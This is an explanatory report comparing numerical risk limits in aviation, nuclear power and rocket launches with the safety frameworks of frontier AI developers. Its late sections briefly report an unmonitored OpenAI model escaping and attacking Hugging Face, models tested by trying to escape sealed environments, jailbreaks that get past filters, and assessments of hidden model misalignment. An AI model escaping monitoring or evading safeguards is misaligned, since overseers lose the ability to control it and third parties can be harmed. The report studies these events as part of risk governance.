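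Hardware parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies can plausibly fail independently, but programmers who work separately may still misunderstand the same difficult part of a problem and make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

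Testing at a realistic scale could easily miss such a connection. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, so engineers who assume independence expect them to fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. So although experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs, they can't confirm it for highly reliable ones.

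Starting from a prior belief about the failure rate doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), cited in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, used Bayesian statistics to combine prior beliefs with test results. If engineers begin with no strong belief about the rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is only about one half. To reach even odds of surviving a billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. They could claim more if they already had good reason to trust the system, but most of their confidence would then come from that prior belief and very little from the test. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by Littlewood, likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

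### Required processes for software

The FAA relies on an industry standard for software instead of estimating the probability of errors. In 1988 it stated that its methods for showing compliance did not generally apply directly to software, because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remained after development and testing. It referred manufacturers to the standard, whose current version is DO-178C.

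DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for software whose failure could be hazardous, and so on down to level E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, for tasks such as writing requirements, reviewing code and keeping records. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a program's decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

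No DO-178C level corresponds to a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C is therefore a safeguard requirement that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become more severe, much like the safeguards that AI developers attach to capability thresholds. When a manufacturer reports that a computerised flight control meets 10⁻⁹, the figure mainly covers physical failures, and the required process has to address coding mistakes.

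Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could. They thought the only options were to lower the reliability requirement to a level that engineers could test or to give up on confirming it by experiment. They found neither appealing, and warned that major disasters were almost certain to become more frequent without a major change in methods. In 2024, however, the FAA kept the values from the Concorde programme because it considered the safety achieved in service, with fail-safe design and a mixture of numbers and judgement, still acceptable. That record supports the whole system of rules, but it can't show how much the software process contributed.

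### The 737 MAX

Checking software against its requirements offers little protection if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to do this when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software responded as its designers had specified.

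Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" in its hazard assessment. A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. A catastrophic rating would have made the probability limit 10,000 times stricter, and relying on one sensor would have broken the rule against single failures, however reliable the sensor was.

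The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and begin to counter it within a few seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor. In the real failure, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to interpret several problems at once. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from a maximum of 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

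The FAA's methods make such assumptions hard to question numerically, because the agency doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Under its 2022 draft, if pilots could recognise a problem and correct it without excessive workload, the analysis could assume they would do so. In a fault tree, this amounts to giving the pilots a success probability of 1. If a sensor instead failed once in 100,000 hours and pilots failed to recover once in a hundred times, the probability of a crash would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

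The 2024 guidance differs from the 2022 draft in several ways that bear on these mistakes. Under the final version, manufacturers should consider how quickly pilots respond, and the examples of shared causes now include errors in flight crew and ground crew operations. The final version also drops a sentence exempting manufacturers from considering hazards that arise when people omit reasonable tasks or perform them wrongly. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they show too steep an angle.

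### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, tightened the rules for failures that give no warning. The previous rules allowed the agency to certify an aircraft on which a hidden failure, combined with one more, could cause a catastrophe. The average probability of catastrophe could be low even if the aircraft was one failure away from it on a few flights.

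An example in the 2022 draft shows the problem. One part fails once in 10 million hours, and its backup can fail unnoticed about once in 250,000 hours. If mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed can reach 0.4 percent. The probability of losing both parts is then

10⁻⁷ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

which is within the limit. But on a flight that begins with a failed backup, the probability of disaster is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

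The new rule applies to catastrophic conditions that arise from two failures, either of which could remain hidden for more than one flight. Manufacturers must first eliminate such combinations as far as practical. For any that remain, the chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the chance of the catastrophic condition must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design in the example fails because 0.4 percent is more than 1 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would solve the problem. Manufacturers must also list the necessary maintenance checks among the aircraft's mandatory limitations. Previously, such checks were only industry practice.

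An advisory group recommended consistent rules on hidden failures in 2010, but the European regulator, EASA, did not adopt them until January 2020. The FAA also used the new rule to standardise its safety criteria across aircraft systems, because modern systems are so interconnected that separate requirements for each could leave some hazards uncovered.

### Machine learning

DO-178C works best for software that people write to meet stated requirements. Engineers can trace each part of such a program back to a requirement and check that it does nothing else. This is much harder with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on large numbers of weights set during training. Engineers usually can't say which requirement a particular weight serves. Tests that exercise all of the program's code also reveal little, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and the mistakes are likely to be in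 the weights.

Regulators have begun with limited uses. In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for introducing AI gradually, starting with less risky applications. It distinguished systems that stop learning before certification from those that continue to learn in service, because an assessment of a system that is still learning may not stay valid. EASA's guidance from the same year covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, were drafting a joint standard for developing AI systems. These efforts extend the existing approach to software, in which regulators require a process rather than a failure rate.

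These efforts concern systems designed for specific tasks, such as recognising a runway. A functional hazard assessment begins with a list of the system's intended functions, and no such list exists for a general-purpose language model. The FAA's definition of the outside events that manufacturers must consider also excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. A risk ceiling for frontier AI would have to include them, because an attacker can search for an input that defeats a safeguard, even if ordinary users would rarely enter it.

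## Nuclear plants and rocket launches: limits on estimated risk

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately. Nuclear regulators estimate the risk from a whole plant, including harm to people who live nearby, and the American launch regulator does the same for a whole rocket flight. The launch limit is legally binding, but the American nuclear numbers are goals, and meeting them isn't enough to get a licence.

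### The 1986 safety goals

For decades American regulators licensed reactors without saying how much risk they accepted. They relied on cautious designs and several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces what followed. In 1986 the agency declared that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, or at least comparable to it. It set two numerical objectives to measure this:

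added risk of prompt death from a reactor accident ≤ 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents

added risk of death from cancer ≤ 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer

The objective for prompt deaths applies to an average person within 1 mile of the site boundary, and the cancer objective applies to people within 10 miles. Earlier versions used 50 miles for cancer, and that figure is still sometimes quoted. An industry method that the NRC has endorsed for new designs translates the objectives into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. Some in the industry had argued for 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

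Deaths among neighbours depend on the weather, the local population and how fast people evacuate, so the objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant. The NRC therefore also uses two targets that depend mainly on the plant. The frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is severely damaged, should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can leave, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Both targets limit the rate per reactor, so a hundred reactors exactly at the core damage target would have one core damage accident a century on average.

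The NRC had also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it never defined the term. In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

### Goals that inform the rules

In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve "as licensing standards or requirements". A plant must instead comply with engineering regulations on its design, construction, testing, operation and maintenance, and the NRC presumes that a compliant plant is adequately safe. The agency's expert advisory committee suggested using the goals to judge the regulations, by checking whether plants built under them are safe enough as a group. In a 2000 paper, the NRC wrote that the 1986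 policy statement was "not a regulation" but had influenced its later decisions.

The goals affect existing plants in two main ways. When NRC staff want to impose an improvement that goes beyond adequate protection, they estimate how much it would reduce the frequency of core damage. If the safety gain is substantial, they then weigh costs against benefits. When a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence, the NRC compares the plant's estimated risk with the two targets. An owner whose plant exceeds a target should propose only changes that don't increase that risk. An owner whose plant is below the targets may propose a small increase, for example by testing some equipment less often. The NRC thus permits offsetting, in which the owner gives up part of a safety margin to run the plant more cheaply.

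The NRC did not tighten its core damage target when reactor designs improved. Manufacturers of new reactors adopted a target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the NRC's. The NRC praised them but refused to make the figure a requirement. The estimated risk of these designs is now well below the NRC's target, and the engineering rules do more than the target to keep it low.

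In March 2026 the agency adopted Part 53, which gives risk estimates a larger role in licensing new reactors. The rule is voluntary, and *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, describes it as an alternative to the existing routes. Applicants propose their own measure of total risk and a target for it. They may use the 1986 objectives but don't have to. Responding to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that core damage may not be a meaningful measure for some designs, such as molten salt reactors. One commenter wanted a fixed number, and another feared that the vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as old ones. The agency replied that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

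### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers estimate these frequencies with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the *initiating events* that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a power cut. For each one they draw an *event tree*, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. They get the probability of each failure from equipment records and fault trees like those used in aviation.

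Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. Its emergency generators all fail to start in 1 of 500 such events, and in 1 of 20 of those cases the staff can't restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of core damage along this branch is

0.05 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

or 5 percent of the NRC's target. If the containment building then fails early in 1 case out of 10, the frequency of a large early release is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The engineers add up the results over all branches and all initiating events. A full assessment then estimates how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would die.

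The engineers also estimate how uncertain each input is. A computer draws a value for each input from its range and recalculates the result, repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an uncertainty band, often reported as the range containing the middle 90 percent.

A wide band can decide whether a plant meets a target. Suppose the median estimate of core damage is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and the top of the band is ten times higher. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for failure rates, the mean is

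median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

The mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the target of 10⁻⁴ even though the median is below it. The NRC's policy is to use the mean, so greater uncertainty generally counts against the plant.

The band covers only what the engineers put into the model. The advisory committee warned in 1987 that no assessment can be complete, and the NRC acknowledged that it could not quantify how well a plant is run as it had quantified other objectives. The 1983 version of the policy left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk.

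Different assumptions can also produce very different results for similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the NRC, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. Analysts originally estimated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to 2. Part of the original gap may have reflected real differences between the plants, but a regulator enforcing a strict limit could have approved one plant and closed the other because of how the analysts did their calculations.

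### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first full assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team analysed two American plants and estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

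Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, weak statistics and the difficulty of modelling shared causes of failure and human behaviour. It still considered the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

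In the accident at Three Mile Island two months later, a valve stuck open and slowly drained the reactor's cooling water, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had been more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often it would. It had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk when regulators worried mostly about the sudden break of a large pipe.

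### Comparing the estimates with the record

Commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Five reactors have had severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts by knocking out the plant's power, so statistically they are closer to one accident than to three. The table gives the rate for each way of counting, with a 95 percent confidence interval that assumes a constant rate and independent events.

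| Count | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five melted cores, 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Three accidents, 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| One accident in the US, about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

The interval for five melted cores is too narrow, because the Fukushima reactors did not fail independently. The count also leaves out smaller fuel melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France.

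At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of 1 in 20,000, the world should have had one accident so far, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. At the NRC's target of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 32 percent. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the study's figure was too low for the world as a whole. It rules out a worldwide average of 1 in a million, because three accidents would be almost impossible at that rate.

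The main objection to these comparisons is that they pool very different reactors. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and made no prediction about Soviet ones. Chernobyl's design could become unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building. Excluding reactors of that design leaves two accidents in a little over 19,000 reactor-years, or about 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. Operators and regulators also made changes after each accident, so the historical average may overstate today's risk.

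But almost any accident looks exceptional afterwards. An analyst could exclude Three Mile Island because operators are now better trained, and Fukushima because few plants face such tsunamis, and arrive at a rate of zero. Counting only accidents at similar plants is fairer, but leaves too few to test the estimates. The interval for American plants runs from half the NRC's large-release target to eleven times its core damage target, so even 5,000 reactor-years are too few to determine whether those plants meet the core damage target.

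### Two levels in the United Kingdom

The UK's nuclear regulator uses an upper and a lower level for each kind of risk. For a member of the public, the upper level is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from an accident at the site, and the lower level is 1 in a million. For an accident that would kill at least 100 people, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Between the two levels, the operator has to show that it has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Below the lower level, inspectors generally stop pressing for further reductions, although the operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues.

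The upper British level is closer to a risk ceiling than anything in the American policy, but for accidents it is the regulator's policy, not a legal limit. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a similar scheme, with an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal, but the Commission adopted only goals. The American goal for prompt deaths is numerically stricter than even the lower British level, though the two measure somewhat different things. A plant that misses the American goal does not automatically lose its licence.

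The two countries may also diverge on the duty to keep reducing risk. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation protection rules while keeping the exposure limits, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported. If the change is adopted, an operator already below a limit would have less regulatory reason to reduce exposure further.

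### The limit on a rocket launch

The FAA, which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the *expected casualties* from each one, meaning the number of people outside the operation whom it would kill or seriously injure per launch, averaged over many repetitions. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA replaced three limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, for falling debris, toxic gas and blast, with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and set a separate limit for re-entry. The total allowed risk rose only slightly, but a launch whose danger comes almost entirely from debris may now pose more than three times as much risk as before.

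To check compliance, analysts simulate how the rocket could fail at each moment of its flight and where the pieces would land. For each populated area, they calculate

expected casualties = P × D × A

where P is the probability that debris lands there, D the number of people per square kilometre, and A the area within which the debris would hurt someone. If P is 1 in 10,000, D is 200 and A is 0.001 square kilometres, the area contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the limit. The analysts add up all areas and failures, along with the risks from gas and blast.

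Rockets fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates, and analysts can estimate a new rocket's rate from the record of comparable new rockets. Most of the safety comes from flying over places where few people live. If the total estimated risk is too high, the operator can choose another route, clear an area or wait for the wind to change. The FAA has also long required equipment that can end a stray rocket's flight, so here too a safeguard requirement supplements the numerical limit.

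A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in a million chance of a hundred casualties have the same expected value. The limit applies per launch, so two hundred launches a year, all at the limit, would produce an average of 0.02 casualties a year.

The FAA has sometimes waived the limit. In *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), it let SpaceX exceed the old debris limit starting in December 2015, seven months before it issued the new rule. It later waived the new limit for certain Starship flights in *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*.

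A launch suits an absolute limit because it is a single event with a date and a planned route, and the exposure ends with the flight. The regulator can withhold permission until the estimated risk is below the limit. For a product that millions of people use every day, the regulator would have to estimate how they might all use it. No one could count the people exposed to it the way an analyst counts those under a flight path, and its makers and users may change it after approval.

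### Conditions that made the limits workable

Launch and nuclear analysts both start from a physical system with known boundaries. A reactor has a fixed design and a finite amount of fuel, and its pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data. Analysts can therefore list accident sequences, though the Lewis group was right that nobody could be sure the list was complete. For unfamiliar designs, such as molten salt reactors, even the choice of what to measure became uncertain.

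The regulators also had enough expertise to challenge an operator's calculation. The NRC's advisory committee questioned the agency's staff about the wording of the goals, the treatment of uncertainty and the definition of a large release. An agency without such experts would have had to accept the operator's number or reject it without good grounds.

Revising the limits on nuclear risk took decades. In 1967, Reginald Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limiting the frequency of reactor accidents according to their severity. The NRC adopted its goals in 1986, after a two-year trial, and did not propose its target for large early releases until 1997. During that time most American reactors were variations on two basic designs, so lessons from one plant usually applied to others, whereas frontier AI developers often replace their models within months.

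## What AI developers have committed to since 2024

Developers wrote the first rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI themselves. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 organisations had voluntarily promised to publish their own by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The 16 included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

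### The promise made in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces what the companies signed. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It would continue developing a model, or release it, only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve this, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

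This commitment has the form of a risk ceiling, because it limits the residual risk whichever safeguards a company uses. But each company sets its own limit and may define it by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The company has to explain its choice, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed the limit.

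The freedom to choose a threshold matters because residual risk can be compared only with another level of risk. Suppose a company's threshold is a model's ability to guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. A filter may stop attackers from using this ability, but the model still has it and stays above the threshold however good the filter is. The company then needs a separate test for whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the Seoul text doesn't include one.

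Most companies defined their thresholds by what a model can do rather than by a level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that several of the largest developers founded, explains why. It considers thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm hard to implement at present because reliable estimates are difficult to produce.

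### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

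The developer first evaluates the model, perhaps by asking it to correct a flawed laboratory protocol or by comparing how well people plan the work with and without it. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full ability, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its early evaluations had left out such basic techniques, an omission that can make a model look safer than it is. It also concluded that testing every three months made its staff rush, so it instead required tests after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms.

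The developer then compares the results with the threshold. This takes judgement, since no test score corresponds exactly to "significantly help". In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had named tests in advance and called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. It found that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the named tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious. However, an argument is harder for an outsider to check than a score.

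If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic calls its set ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". Its 2024 plan had four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls limit who may use the model with fewer restrictions. Fast filters screen requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring looks for misuse the filters missed, and a response team repairs the safeguards when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past them. Other measures protect the model's weights from theft.

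In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its protection against model theft by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this.

Next, the developer judges the remaining risk. Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using its products nor stealing its model weights would make individuals or small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This wording doesn't settle whether a model could raise their yearly chance of causing one from, say, 0.5% to 0.6%. One reviewer might call that increase significant because it is a fifth of the original risk, while another might dismiss it because it is only a tenth of a percentage point.

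The developer then either releases the model, strengthens the safeguards and repeats the judgement, or holds the model back. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision.

### Five frameworks compared

The table lists the main rules of five developers, taken from the versions dated in its first row. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have revised their rules since then.

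| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | September 2025 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| What triggers action | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Four thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, AI that could sabotage important work, automated research | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Ability to enable a listed catastrophe, or to help significantly towards one | Tests of answers to dangerous requests and of honesty |
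| What is required | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Its own planned protections; stronger ones are only recommendations to the industry | Security matched to the capability, and a reasoned case for safety before release | No release at high risk; a halt to development at critical risk | Refusals and filters good enough to pass the tests |
| How the company judges residual risk | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Absolute risk after safeguards, weighed against benefits | Whether risk is at an acceptable level | Whether risk has fallen to "moderate" | By the test results |
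| Number for acceptable risk | None; numbers only for severity | None | None | None | None; fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests answered |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases also the board and a trust | Internal review bodies | Senior managers | xAI's own staff |
| Can the company relax the rule? | Yes, if a rival lacks comparable safeguards and other conditions hold | Yes, and its promise to delay depends on its rivals | Yes, for security, if similar public models have less | The threshold excludes catastrophes possible without the model | Yes, by changing the tests or limits |

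No company in the table states a maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI comes closest to a numerical rule, with a limit of 1 in 20 on how often its model answers requests it should refuse. xAI also required its model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Both numbers measure safeguard strength or model behaviour, not the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Meta's rule forbids releasing a model until the risk left after safeguards has fallen to "moderate". This is a qualitative ceiling on risk, though it may miss dangers that several models share.

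### OpenAI's framework, before and after Hugging Face

OpenAI's 2023 framework also set a qualitative ceiling. The company graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and could release the model only if the grade was medium or lower. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

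The change was partly a relabeling, because the 2025 grades measure what a model can do before safeguards. A model graded "High" in 2025 might have been graded "medium" under the old system if it had a good filter. But OpenAI also no longer has to show that the risk after safeguards falls within a named grade. Instead, it has to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and publish its reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to add reports on the effectiveness of its safeguards to its existing reports on capabilities.

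In August 2026, after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as a further reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now required monitoring that adds about 20 percent to computing costs on its most capable training runs.

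OpenAI did not appear to have published the new framework by the start of December, but it had described some practices that may go into it. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live access to the internet and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. It also tests its sealed-off environments by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. These safeguard requirements address the danger from unreleased models, which the 2025 framework handled badly. That framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased.

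OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and sets out tiers for four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* had dropped mass manipulation from the dangers it tracks, so the two documents differ on which risks OpenAI has promised to control.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

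Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable", but the pledge applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and it required the company to stop if those safeguards weren't good enough.

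Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, it recommends that every developer have security strong enough to resist most operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

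Anthropic still promises to delay development or release of "highly capable" models, those past its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. It makes no promise to delay if a close rival has weak protections, which is probably when the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

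Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. It also found that the old policy's lists of controls for each capability level were too rigid for models that didn't exist yet. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, without prescribing how.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

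Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and its riskier internal ones. The company must estimate the absolute risk left after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and admit when the risk is significant even if Anthropic's own contribution to it is small. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy.

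Anthropic has described these reports as quantifying risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims, expressed largely in words. For example, it concludes that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". A regulator could compare such a claim with a risk ceiling only after agreeing with the company on what "low" means as a probability. The reports do make the reasoning public, which the old pledge alone did not.

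### Critics and defenders of version 3.0

The blogger thezvi objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility had become the policy's basic principle. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow or stop among his complaints. He also criticised a separate Anthropic compliance document for having no binding rules on models the company uses internally.

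*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made. They include strict filtering of biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's law on frontier developers. thezvi agreed that these were sacrifices. They are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved under its present leaders, but they don't oblige it to keep behaving that way, and Calvin's complaint was about what it has bound itself to do.

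GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the change a qualified defence, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company wouldn't follow. It adds that the change may turn out well or badly, depending on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies respond. The defence is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge when it became burdensome. But the pledge would have had some value even then, because Anthropic would have had to break it in public when the danger was greatest, whereas under version 3.0 it can carry on without breaking any commitment.

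### A threshold that was hard to read

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a capability threshold can require a lot of judgement even when it contains a number. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, and the measure would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

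Anthropic had trouble with this threshold well before it wrote version 3.0. By February 2026, it found that confidently ruling out an earlier form of the threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition in April because readers couldn't tell whether "double" referred to progress or to researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again, to specify that AI speeding up research would not count if other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed the same.

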